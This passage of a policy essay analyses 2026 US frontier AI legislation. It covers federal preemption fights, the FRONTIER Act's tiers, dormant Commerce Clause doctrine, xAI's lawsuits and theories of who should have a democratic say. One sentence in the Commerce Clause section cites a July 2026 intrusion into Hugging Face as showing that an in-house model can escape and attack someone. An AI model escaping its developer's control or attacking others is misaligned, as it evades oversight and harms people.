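President Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress, by issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information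 Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order repealed no state laws, so its effect depends on lawsuits and the threat of losing broadband funding.

It is hard to tell whether the order worked. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 2026, compared with 39 by the same point in 2025. But Republican-controlled and Democratic-controlled states had acted at similar rates. States that had passed laws had less broadband money at stake on average ($742 million) than those that hadn't ($921 million), which might suggest that the threat had an effect. But California hadn't yet passed an AI law that year, and moving it to the other group reverses the comparison, to $874 million and $780 million.

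The pressure was more direct in Utah, where the White House sent its letter calling HB 286 "unfixable" to the majority leader of the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). No federal frontier law existed for HB 286 to contradict. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, won a primary against a sitting state senator in June with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back. Opposing the White House on the bill evidently didn't end his career, though his win doesn't show that Republican voters wanted the bill.

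The executive branch can also act on AI when Congress has not. Bullock reports that on 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. He objects that the government improvised with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. He thinks Congress should pass a law because, without one, the executive branch will handle each emergency as it sees fit.

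### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give large frontier developers duties much like those in the state laws and also require regular audits by licensed "independent verification organizations". In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model.

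The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, sent a letter opposing the freeze. They warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures". The letter is weak evidence of what most of the country's more than 7,000 state legislators think, but its signers came from 42 states.

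Their fear about the courts had some basis. Bullock could find no preemption law that used the phrase "specifically regulating". In cases on similar wording, courts have often judged a state law by what it does, regardless of its stated subject. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a rule about which chatbots a company may offer to children could count as a rule about development if the company could obey it only by retraining the model. Trahan's own office acknowledged to Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that the draft's freeze would go beyond the frontier laws and also cover a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarks.

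The sponsors narrowed the clause before introducing the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They publish transparency reports and report incidents.
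- **Large** ones also have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check their compliance.
- **Very large** ones have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion. They also keep a licensed verification organisation that judges whether their precautions are adequate.

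That last duty goes further than the Illinois audit, which checks only compliance. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. No enacted state frontier law contains such a power. The federal bill may therefore not be the moderate alternative for someone who opposed SB 1047 because of its limits on releasing models.

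The preemption clause, Section 9(b), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, which suggests that the word "new" would not protect existing laws. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for children, and rules on government purchasing. The clause would therefore do nothing about the age-verification conflict that Schruers described.

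At the December debate, Fiefia criticised the FRONTIER Act for a three-year preemption provision. The three-year limit comes from the June draft, and Trahan's July summary of the new bill mentions no time limit. Criticism from 2026 may concern either text, so it is worth checking which one before quoting it.

### What a federal floor would change

On 19 November Trahan released a new outline that replaces the clause with what it calls "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This addresses the worry that most states have no frontier law. It does much less for people who want companies to have a single set of rules, because Illinois could keep its stricter duties and other states could add more.

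A floor also needs someone to decide which law is more protective, and that isn't always obvious. Take two invented companies that have both trained models above 10^26 operations:

- The first has $100 million in yearly revenue and has spent $2 billion on AI development in three years. It would be a large developer under the July bill but not in Illinois, where the threshold is $500 million in revenue.
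- The second has $600 million in yearly revenue and has spent $700 million. It is a large developer in Illinois but would not be one under the July bill.

The federal bill protects the public more in the first case, and Illinois does in the second. Penalties raise the same problem. Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the July bill allows $1 million for each day. The Illinois maximum is therefore higher for a repeat violation lasting one or two days, and the federal maximum is higher from the fourth day. Courts would reach different results depending on whether they compared whole laws or single clauses. The November version might settle this, but its full text had not appeared by the end of that month.

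The bill is unlikely to pass soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte because he had not agreed to her changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

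H.R. 9925 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, and a member will then have to reintroduce it in the new Democratic House. At the debate on 1 December, Fiefia doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler didn't expect one either. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. A state that decides in its 2027 session to wait for Congress will probably wait more than a year.

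### Who has backed a federal bill

A simple way to test a speaker who opposes a state bill because she prefers federal rules is to ask which federal bill she supports and whether its duties are comparable to the state bill's. Before June 2026 she could have said that there was no serious federal bill to support, but that excuse is much weaker now.

Scott Peters has been consistent. He signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047 and co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act two years later, saying that he wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Lofgren isn't among the bill's six sponsors, but a member can support a bill without sponsoring it, so the fair way to learn her position is to ask her. Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium, which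 had no safety duties, but in 2026 he wrote a bill that did. His hesitation over the November version could mean that he cares more about uniformity than about the duties, or that he dislikes one of the other changes.

The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March, but none had passed as of June. When the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) found it unclear whether the administration would back it. By then, the White House had helped to stop Utah's bill.

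CCIA's position is also incomplete. Schruers said in December that he wanted a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the FRONTIER Act, but neither CCIA nor any frontier developer was among them. Their absence doesn't prove that they oppose the bill, because the office chose whom to quote. But a reporter who hears a company call for national rules can ask whether it supports H.R. 9925 and, if not, which duty it would remove.

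The same test applies to supporters of state laws. If they want states to act only because Congress hasn't, they should be willing to accept a federal law that does the same job. Several have come close to doing so. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* quotes Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice) calling the July bill "very much a step in the right direction", and it includes praise from Secure AI, which had helped shape SB 315. Bullock had judged the June draft harmful on balance because of its preemption clause, but he called the July bill the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation insisted on critical changes, objecting to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

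Fiefia told the December audience that Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as deepfakes and children's safety to the states, but his own bill's provisions on safety plans and incident reports deal largely with catastrophic risks. He can defend bringing the bill back in 2027 on the ground that Congress still hasn't acted. Once Congress does act, Utah should, by his own reasoning, defer to federal law on those provisions.

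## When a state law burdens people in other states

Until Congress passes a frontier AI law, the Constitution is the main limit on how far a state's law can reach. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. The Supreme Court has long read the clause as also restricting state laws that burden this trade, even when Congress has not acted. This unwritten restriction is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

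A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to help its own. Its laws may not burden interstate commerce far more than their local benefits justify, and they may not directly control transactions that take place wholly outside the state.

Perault and Ramaswamy, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, concede that few AI proposals openly discriminate. The closest example in the frontier laws may be RAISE's exemption for academic research at accredited colleges in New York. A university elsewhere might complain of unequal treatment, but only if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which few universities could afford. The serious arguments concern the other two limits.

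### Cantaloupes and pork

The test for excessive burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state, so that buyers would know the high-quality melons came from Arizona. The company was already packing them 31 miles away in California, and would have had to build a packing shed for about $200,000 to handle a crop worth about $700,000.

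The Supreme Court ruled for the company. It held that a law which treats everyone alike and affects interstate commerce only incidentally is valid unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative [claimed] local benefits." Judges call this comparison Pike balancing.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made the test harder to use. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever the farm was. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the farms that had to change were in other states. The producers sued and lost 5–4, but the justices disagreed about why:

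| Justices | Could judges weigh these costs against these benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Result they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back for the weighing |

Six justices thought judges could weigh the law's burdens against its benefits, and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. The producers still lost because only four justices held both views.

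This split matters when someone cites *Ross* against an AI law. Only four justices found the burden too small, and the four dissenters would have let the case continue without deciding who should win. Perault and Ramaswamy incorrectly write that a majority found the burden too small and that the dissenters would have invalidated California's law. The Court ruled on the complaint alone, so the producers never had to prove their cost figures.

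### Control over what happens elsewhere

In *Ross*, the producers mainly argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. No justice accepted this argument. Many state laws affect production elsewhere, because companies often find it easier to make one product for everyone. The Court read its older cases on extraterritorial effect (a law's effect on conduct outside the state) more narrowly, as mostly about states that tied local prices to prices elsewhere to protect local businesses or consumers.

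Some lower courts still apply a stricter version. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a preliminary injunction against a Minnesota law that limited what manufacturers could charge for drugs that eventually reached a Minnesota consumer, even when the manufacturer sold them to a wholesaler outside the state. The law covered generic and off-patent drugs, though Perault and Ramaswamy describe it as a law about insulin. The decision binds federal courts in seven states from Arkansas to North Dakota, but not in California, New York, Illinois or Colorado.

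The Minnesota case is a loose precedent because a frontier safety law sets no prices. Perault and Ramaswamy object that RAISE would make a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about safety decisions made and carried out there. But California won the pork case even though its law also depended on what happened on farms in other states.

Opponents would have a stronger case against the duties on models used only in-house. California could ban certain pork because it was being sold in California. SB 315, by contrast, requires a large developer to describe how it manages the risks of models it may never offer to anyone in Illinois, and a court might reasonably ask how that relates to business in the state. Illinois could answer that an in-house model can escape or attack someone, as the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face showed, and that the victims could be in Illinois.

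### Outsiders without a vote

*South Carolina State Highway Department v. Barnwell Bros.* (1938) explains why judges should protect outsiders. South Carolina had banned trucks wider than 90 inches or heavier than 20,000 pounds, limits that many trucks from other states exceeded. In a footnote, Justice Harlan Stone wrote that when a law's burden "falls principally upon those without the state", the usual political restraints are unlikely to work, because legislators don't lose votes by burdening people who can't vote in their state.

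The Court nevertheless upheld the limits. They also applied to South Carolina's own truckers and shippers, and Stone saw this as a safeguard because insiders who share a burden have a reason to fight it, which also helps outsiders.

Courts still use this reasoning, but mainly to support a conclusion they have reached on other grounds. When the Supreme Court upheld Minnesota's ban on certain plastic milk containers in 1981, it noted that the ban also hurt major companies within the state. In *Ross*, farmers in Iowa had no vote on California's ballot measure and still lost. The four justices who thought the burden too small expected producers to pass at least some of the cost on to Californians. A company that argues it had no vote gives a judge a reason to look closely at a law, but it still has to show that the law breaks one of the three limits.

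The safeguard in *Barnwell* works better in some states than in others. Most of the big developers are in California, so out-of-state developers that disliked SB 1047 benefited from the California companies' fight against it. In Illinois, the best-known companies that SB 315 binds are based elsewhere, although Anthropic had enough influence to get changes to the text. A small Texas startup that pays slightly more for a model because of the bill's audit requirement had no vote or lobbyist in Illinois.

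### Developers with no tie to the state

Perault and Ramaswamy give the example of a developer in Washington State that trains its model there and never does business in California. They argue that the developer could still be liable under AB 1018, the California bill on disparate impacts, because the bill is not limited to models developed or sold in California.

RAISE, as passed in 2025, had such a limit. It covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Perault and Ramaswamy reply that this helps little, because someone else could use the model for a service in New York. The developer might then be liable even if it had never dealt with a New Yorker, or had explicitly prohibited the model's use there.

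Their reading is fair, since the clause depends on where a model is in use, regardless of who brought it there. The definitions of a developer in SB 1047 and SB 53 don't mention location, so on paper they reach even further than RAISE. A court would probably read them more narrowly. Andreessen Horowitz itself argued in 2024 that state law is presumed not to apply outside the state. The Constitution's limits on personal jurisdiction also generally prevent a state's courts from hearing a case against a company that hasn't deliberately done something connected with that state. A developer with no ties to New York would therefore have a good defence before a judge even considered interstate commerce.

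The argument is even weaker when applied to small companies. Perault and Ramaswamy write that "every open source AI model developer" would have to comply with the state proposals, and that small companies often have no general counsel. This may be a fair worry about AB 1018 or Colorado's 2024 law, but it is wrong about RAISE. Any company that had spent enough on computing to be bound by the act as passed could also afford a lawyer. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not cover most small companies either.

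The four justices in *Ross* who found the burden too small pointed out that pork producers had several ways to limit their costs. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers, especially small ones, have fewer:

| Option | Pork producer | Developer that hosts its model | Developer of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | Change every barn | Publish one safety framework | Publish one safety framework |
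| Separate the business by state | Keep separate herds | Possible for product features, but not for training or testing | Not possible once others have the weights |
| Leave the state | Stop selling there | Block users by location, with some leaks | Cannot recall copies or control their use |
| Pass on the cost | Raise the price of pork | Raise subscription and business prices | Only if it sells something else |

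A common reply is that companies can tailor their products to each state. Sports-betting apps, for instance, check where a user is before taking a bet. This works for rules about what a user sees, such as a warning required only in New York, but not for rules about how a company tests a model or protects its weights, because the same model serves everyone. Perault and Ramaswamy are right that a safety framework describing the risks in just one state would probably violate the law.

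Being able to separate operations by state matters less when complying costs little. Pork producers wanted to keep separate herds because changing every barn was expensive. An AI developer with a safety framework for California can give New York the same document.

Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that companies can't pass on the cost of a free chatbot, so a New York law could end free access for all Americans. They admit that a judge might treat free access as merely a company's preferred way of doing business. Big developers also sell subscriptions and business access, and they could raise those prices. Compliance costs on the scale of the earlier example would probably not end free chatbots.

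Opponents' strongest example is a ban on releasing an open-weight model. RAISE as passed prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Since nobody can publish weights everywhere except New York, enforcing the ban there would have kept the model from people in every state. None of the three enacted laws now contains such a ban, but the argument would apply again if a state passed a bill like SB 1047.

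### Weighing a disclosure law

*Pike* requires judges to compare a law's burdens with its benefits but doesn't explain how to measure them. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, complain that the Court in *Pike* simply called Arizona's requirement a "straightjacket" and the state's interest "minimal". They also ask when a burden becomes "clearly excessive". A law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, but it is unclear whether one that costs $3 or $4 would.

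To illustrate the comparison with made-up figures, suppose a state with 4% of the country's population requires ten large developers, all based elsewhere, to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Suppose also that customers across the country end up paying the cost in proportion to population.

| Entry | Yearly figure | Evidence a court would need |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of compliance | $50 million | Company accounts and staff time, checked by someone independent |
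| Part the companies would have paid anyway | $40 million | Frameworks they published before the law, and their duties in other states |
| Added cost | $10 million | The difference between the two figures above |
| Added cost outside the state | $9.6 million | Prices and sales in each state |
| Chance of a disaster involving a frontier model | 1 in 1,000 | Incident records, tests of models and expert forecasts |
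| National damage if it happens | $200 billion | Disaster models, including a value for lives lost |
| Reduction in the chance because of the law | One-tenth | Signs that developers changed what they did and that the changes worked |
| National benefit | $20 million | The product of the three figures above |
| Benefit inside the state | $0.8 million | Where the damage would probably fall |

To get the national benefit, multiply the risk by the reduction and the damage:

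0.001 × 0.1 × $200 billion = $20 million.

The state's share is 4%, or $0.8 million. The law therefore costs outsiders twelve times as much as it benefits residents, and a judge who accepted these figures might well strike it down.

The cost estimate may be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the benefit estimate could be wrong by far more. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100, the local benefit rises to $8 million, and the burden no longer looks clearly excessive. If the law makes developers write documents but doesn't change how they work, the benefit is close to zero.

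Under *Pike*, courts also consider whether a state could protect the same interest with less effect on interstate commerce. Suppose accepting a framework filed in California would save $8 million of the added $10 million without reducing safety. The cost to outsiders would fall to $1.92 million, or 2.4 times the local benefit. Evidence of such an option could matter more to a case than a better estimate of the total.

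A judge would have to decide whether the burden counts at all before considering these numbers. The four justices who found the burden too small in *Ross* did not treat compliance costs alone as enough of a burden. The challenger also has to prove that the burden is clearly excessive, so a lack of evidence usually helps the state.

Ramaswamy and Perault want legislatures to publish estimates of a bill's costs and benefits, and the alternatives they rejected, before passing it. They also propose reviewing the law every six to twelve months and creating an anonymous portal where companies could report their compliance costs. They accept that better evidence could save some laws as well as defeat others. These ideas are mostly sensible, but the anonymous reports would need checking because companies that want a law struck down have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

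They are less careful about benefits. In their 2025 article, they wrote that RAISE didn't include "a single provision that strengthens protections" against unsafe or harmful use. Yet the same article quotes RAISE's requirement that developers put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk, even if it's fair to doubt that those safeguards would work.

### Safety gained in other states

Under the invented law, people outside the state pay $9.6 million and gain $19.2 million in expected safety. Residents also gain twice what they pay. The law fails only because the test compares outsiders' costs with residents' benefits and leaves out outsiders' $19.2 million gain.

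In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that let the state block takeover offers for companies, including offers to shareholders in other states. The Court held that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting nonresident shareholders, so there was "nothing to be weighed in the balance" in the law's favour where it burdened out-of-state transactions.

There are good reasons for the rule. Illinois voters did not elect their legislators to look after people in Texas, and Texans may prefer cheaper models to a small reduction in risk. If a state could count benefits everywhere, it could defend almost any national rule by claiming to know what is good for the rest of the country. Large states also have less need to count outside benefits. In a state with California's share of the population, about 12%, the same law would cost outsiders less than four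 times its local benefit.

But the rule is hard to square with the reasoning in *Barnwell*, which was about outsiders' lack of political power. A Texan who would be safer under an Illinois law has no more say in Illinois than a Texan who would pay more because of it. If a court blocks the law, the first Texan loses protection without having had a vote, and the test doesn't clearly account for her loss.

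The shareholders in *MITE* also differ from the people a frontier law protects, because Illinois could have protected its own shareholders without interfering with offers to everyone else. A law that makes a model less likely to help start an epidemic in Chicago also reduces the risk in Indiana.

A reasonable compromise would be for courts to count safety benefits to people in other states only as an offset to the costs those people bear. A state would still need a real local benefit to justify its law, but a challenger couldn't cite the costs to outsiders while ignoring the benefits to them. No Supreme Court decision clearly adopts this approach. Ramaswamy and Perault, by contrast, suggest that attorneys general report what other states' AI laws cost their own residents, but don't ask them to report the benefits.

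This limit applies to judges. Legislators can consider people in other states when they vote. Whether they should is a moral question that the dormant Commerce Clause doesn't settle.

### The Colorado lawsuit

The best-known Commerce Clause challenge to a state AI law concerns Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024. The law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* treats Colorado's approach as separate from the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

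Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Colorado law on 9 April 2026, claiming that it was too vague and violated the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, xAI objected that the law applied to any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever it was developed or used. The company also argued that it might have to retrain its models nationwide, a burden it called clearly excessive compared with speculative local benefits.

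xAI has its headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado, as Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, notes. But it offers its Grok models to people there, so it isn't the developer with no tie to the state that Perault and Ramaswamy describe.

The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April. It cited Executive Order 14365 in its complaint but relied only on equal protection, arguing that the law forced companies to discriminate and wrongly exempted efforts to increase diversity. The department made no Commerce Clause claim, so its involvement doesn't support the argument that the law burdens people in other states.

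Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The order followed a joint motion by xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, as Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, though a headline such as Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) could give the mistaken impression that Colorado had lost.

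Colorado then replaced the law before it took effect, when Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments. From January 2027, developers must tell business customers about a system's uses, limits and training data. Those customers must tell people when an automated system has contributed to an adverse decision, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The new law also leaves out the diversity exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

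The lawsuit may have added pressure to a rewrite that was already under way. Polis had spent two years asking for changes, and his working group published a draft on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued. The new law weakens xAI's Commerce Clause claim, because the argument about retraining depended largely on the duty that Colorado removed.

The case isn't over. Colorado adopted rules for the new law in late November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says xAI has 28 days after the adoption of the final rules to ask for an injunction. If it does, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on the request.

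### Rulings on other AI laws

A California case may be a better guide to how courts will treat disclosure laws. xAI is challenging a state law that requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. A district court refused to block the law. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that a Ninth Circuit panel also seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November. The judges mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. This is encouraging for SB 53, since the Ninth Circuit covers California, but judges' remarks don't decide a case. xAI's claims are mainly about speech and trade secrets, so even a ruling for California might not show much about how courts would treat burdens on other states.

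No court appears to have ruled on SB 53, RAISE or SB 315 by early December 2026. The amended RAISE Act and the first duties under SB 315 take effect in January 2027, but a company can sue earlier, as xAI did in Colorado. Waiting can hurt a company's case. xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images nearly three months after the governor signed it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused an injunction mainly because of the delay and never discussed whether the law was likely to be unconstitutional.

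## Principles for deciding whose interests count

Whether a legislator should consider people in other states depends partly on who ought to have a say in a state's law. Four answers come up in disputes over frontier AI bills: the state's residents, everyone subject to the law, everyone whose interests it affects, and everyone a legislator chooses to speak for.

### Why a vote can't settle the question

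Suppose California held a referendum on whether Texans should have a say in its AI laws. If only Californians voted, they would probably keep the Texans out, but if Texans voted too, they would already have the say in dispute. An earlier referendum could decide who votes in this one, but someone would have to decide who votes in that one too, and so on.

Philosophers call this the boundary problem, the name Frederick Whelan gave it in a 1983 paper. Whelan concluded that democratic theory "cannot itself provide any solution" to disputes over boundaries, because a method for making group decisions presupposes a group. *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (Arrhenius 2018) discusses the example of Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement went to a vote in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic, while the British government acted for the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style unionist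 would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called those boundaries arbitrary, though both the unionist and the nationalist could be committed democrats.

Arrhenius thinks Whelan was too pessimistic. He argues that a voting procedure was never meant to determine who gets to vote, so that choice has to come from whatever justifies voting, such as a fair distribution of power. This seems right, and it means that "let the people of California decide" is no argument for leaving out Texans, because it assumes that they don't belong to the group, which is the point in dispute.

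### Four things that "counting" can mean

People often talk past each other about outsiders because "having a say" can mean several things. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) lists ways of influencing a decision that range from voting and speaking at a council meeting to a "passive" kind, where officials must review how their decision affects people. For a state bill, it helps to separate four meanings. A person can *have a vote* for the officials who decide, or *be heard* by testifying or writing to them. Officials can also *weigh her interests*, whether or not she speaks, and *consider her expertise*, even if she has nothing at stake.

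Legislators should weigh the interests of a toddler in Fresno, even though the toddler can't vote, testify or offer expertise. An auditor from Ohio may know better than anyone in Sacramento whether an audit rule would work. That is a good reason to consult her about audits, but it doesn't justify letting her vote in California.

In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller (2020) uses the example of a committee choosing among job candidates. The candidates have a great deal at stake, and the committee should read their applications and consider each impartially, but nobody thinks the candidates should sit on the committee. The same goes for the employees of companies bidding for a government contract, whose jobs may depend on the result.

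### Residents only

Robert Goodin rejects the residents-only rule but makes a good case for it in his chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). People who live near each other usually deal with each other more often, about more things, more deeply and more predictably than they do with people far away. Negotiating each dispute separately would waste their time, so they benefit from shared standing rules. If people should also help make the rules they live under, these neighbors should form a local electorate.

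Miller adds an argument about equality. In a single vote the losing side usually gets nothing, but over many votes on different subjects, each person can expect to win more often than she loses. That works only if the membership is stable and the same majority doesn't win every time. He also thinks democracies need solidarity. People obey laws they dislike out of respect for fellow members who do the same, and majorities avoid policies that others couldn't accept. A group assembled to vote on one AI bill would have no history of making these concessions to one another.

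Miller's argument is about countries, and it fits an American state less well. Californians share schools, roads and water, so they have reason to decide about those together. But in an epidemic started with a model's help, a family in Fresno would have much the same interests as a family in Texas. Miller distinguishes who decides, where the decision applies, and which subjects the group may decide, and he says any of the three can change when they don't match. Moving decisions about frontier AI to Congress would be one way to give Texans a say without giving them a vote in California.

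The main objection to the residents-only rule is that voters can push dangers onto their neighbours. Arrhenius imagines the US government holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. A test in Nevada would expose Americans to the fallout, but if the test were at the southern border, the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. Americans choose the border, and under the residents-only rule their decision is fully democratic. He also gives a real example, Barsebäck, a nuclear plant on the Swedish coast across from Copenhagen. All of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of the plant, but Danes could do little more than lobby the Swedes about its location.

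Defenders can answer that the Danes needed protection more than a vote in Sweden. Miller holds that decision-makers owe outsiders' interests "due consideration", which sometimes calls for consulting outsiders and, more rarely, for including them in the decision. Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, would limit what a group may do rather than give a vote to everyone it affects. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, American courts similarly limit what states may do, partly for the reason given in *Barnwell*, that outsiders have no vote.

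Under this answer, the residents-only rule determines who votes but not whose interests count. Someone who says "only Illinoisans should decide" may be right about who should vote, but that doesn't justify ignoring a death in Indiana.

### Everyone subject to the law

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who has to obey a group's decisions. Miller traces an early version to the political scientist Robert Dahl. The reasoning is that people who live under rules backed by force risk being dominated, and that a voice and a vote give them some protection. The principle explains why it was wrong to deny women the vote while requiring them to obey the law.

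Critics object that giving a vote to everyone subject to a law would include far too many people. Arrhenius points out that, in one natural sense, everyone on Earth is bound by South African law, because anyone who went there and broke it could be prosecuted. Some laws apply even to people who never visit the country. Goodin notes that states have long claimed the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, wherever it happens, and that many now claim the same right for terrorism. Under this principle, people worldwide would get a vote on parts of a country's criminal code.

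Miller replies that being subject to a law counts only when it actually shapes a person's life. A foreign law that someone has never heard of, about an offence she will never commit, doesn't threaten her autonomy. If a state's laws reach too far, the state should narrow them rather than extend the vote. On this view, a Texas founder with duties under one California law could reasonably complain that the law shouldn't apply to her, but she would have no claim to vote in California, because Texas governs the rest of her life.

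The principle works well for votes, but it is poorly suited to laws that protect people from what others do. SB 53 gives duties to a few developers. A Californian with no duties under it still qualifies for a vote because she lives under the state's other laws, while a Nevadan who faces the same risk from the same model doesn't qualify for anything. Miller accepts that the principle can be too narrow. If a residents' association plans to plant trees and repaint buildings on your street, you would expect a chance to speak, even though the association can't force you to do anything.

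### Everyone affected

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, so it covers the Nevadan. An earlier version appears in the Roman-law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Fung and Gray recount that Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but saw at once that it had strange results. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that his own people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. The principle can also take votes away. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* defines it as a say for "all and only" those affected, so a resident who cared about schools but not zoning might get a vote only on schools.

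Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) expands the principle much further. The first step concerns who is "actually" affected. If Illinois's SB 315 works, a woman in Indiana is safer because it passed, so the vote affected her. Had it failed, her life would have gone on as before, and it would be natural to say that the vote had not affected her. Whether she should have had a vote then depends on the result, which could depend on whether people like her had voted.

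To escape this circle, Goodin counts everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision would affect. Because a government could decide almost anything, and some of those possible decisions would affect almost anyone, he concludes that nearly everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything.

Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the principle. According to Miller, philosophers who favour a worldwide electorate concede that nobody could put it into practice. Others try to stop the expansion earlier. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends the "actually affected" version against Goodin's charge of incoherence. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, mention a middle option, counting those who are *probably* affected. Under that version, the Indiana woman's claim depends on evidence about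 the risk and about whether the law reduces it. Supporters and opponents of the bill disagree about both.

Another way to limit the principle, which Arrhenius favours, is to give people influence in proportion to their stakes. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, keeps voting as an equal right for everyone but makes other claims proportional to a person's essential interests in self-determination and self-development.

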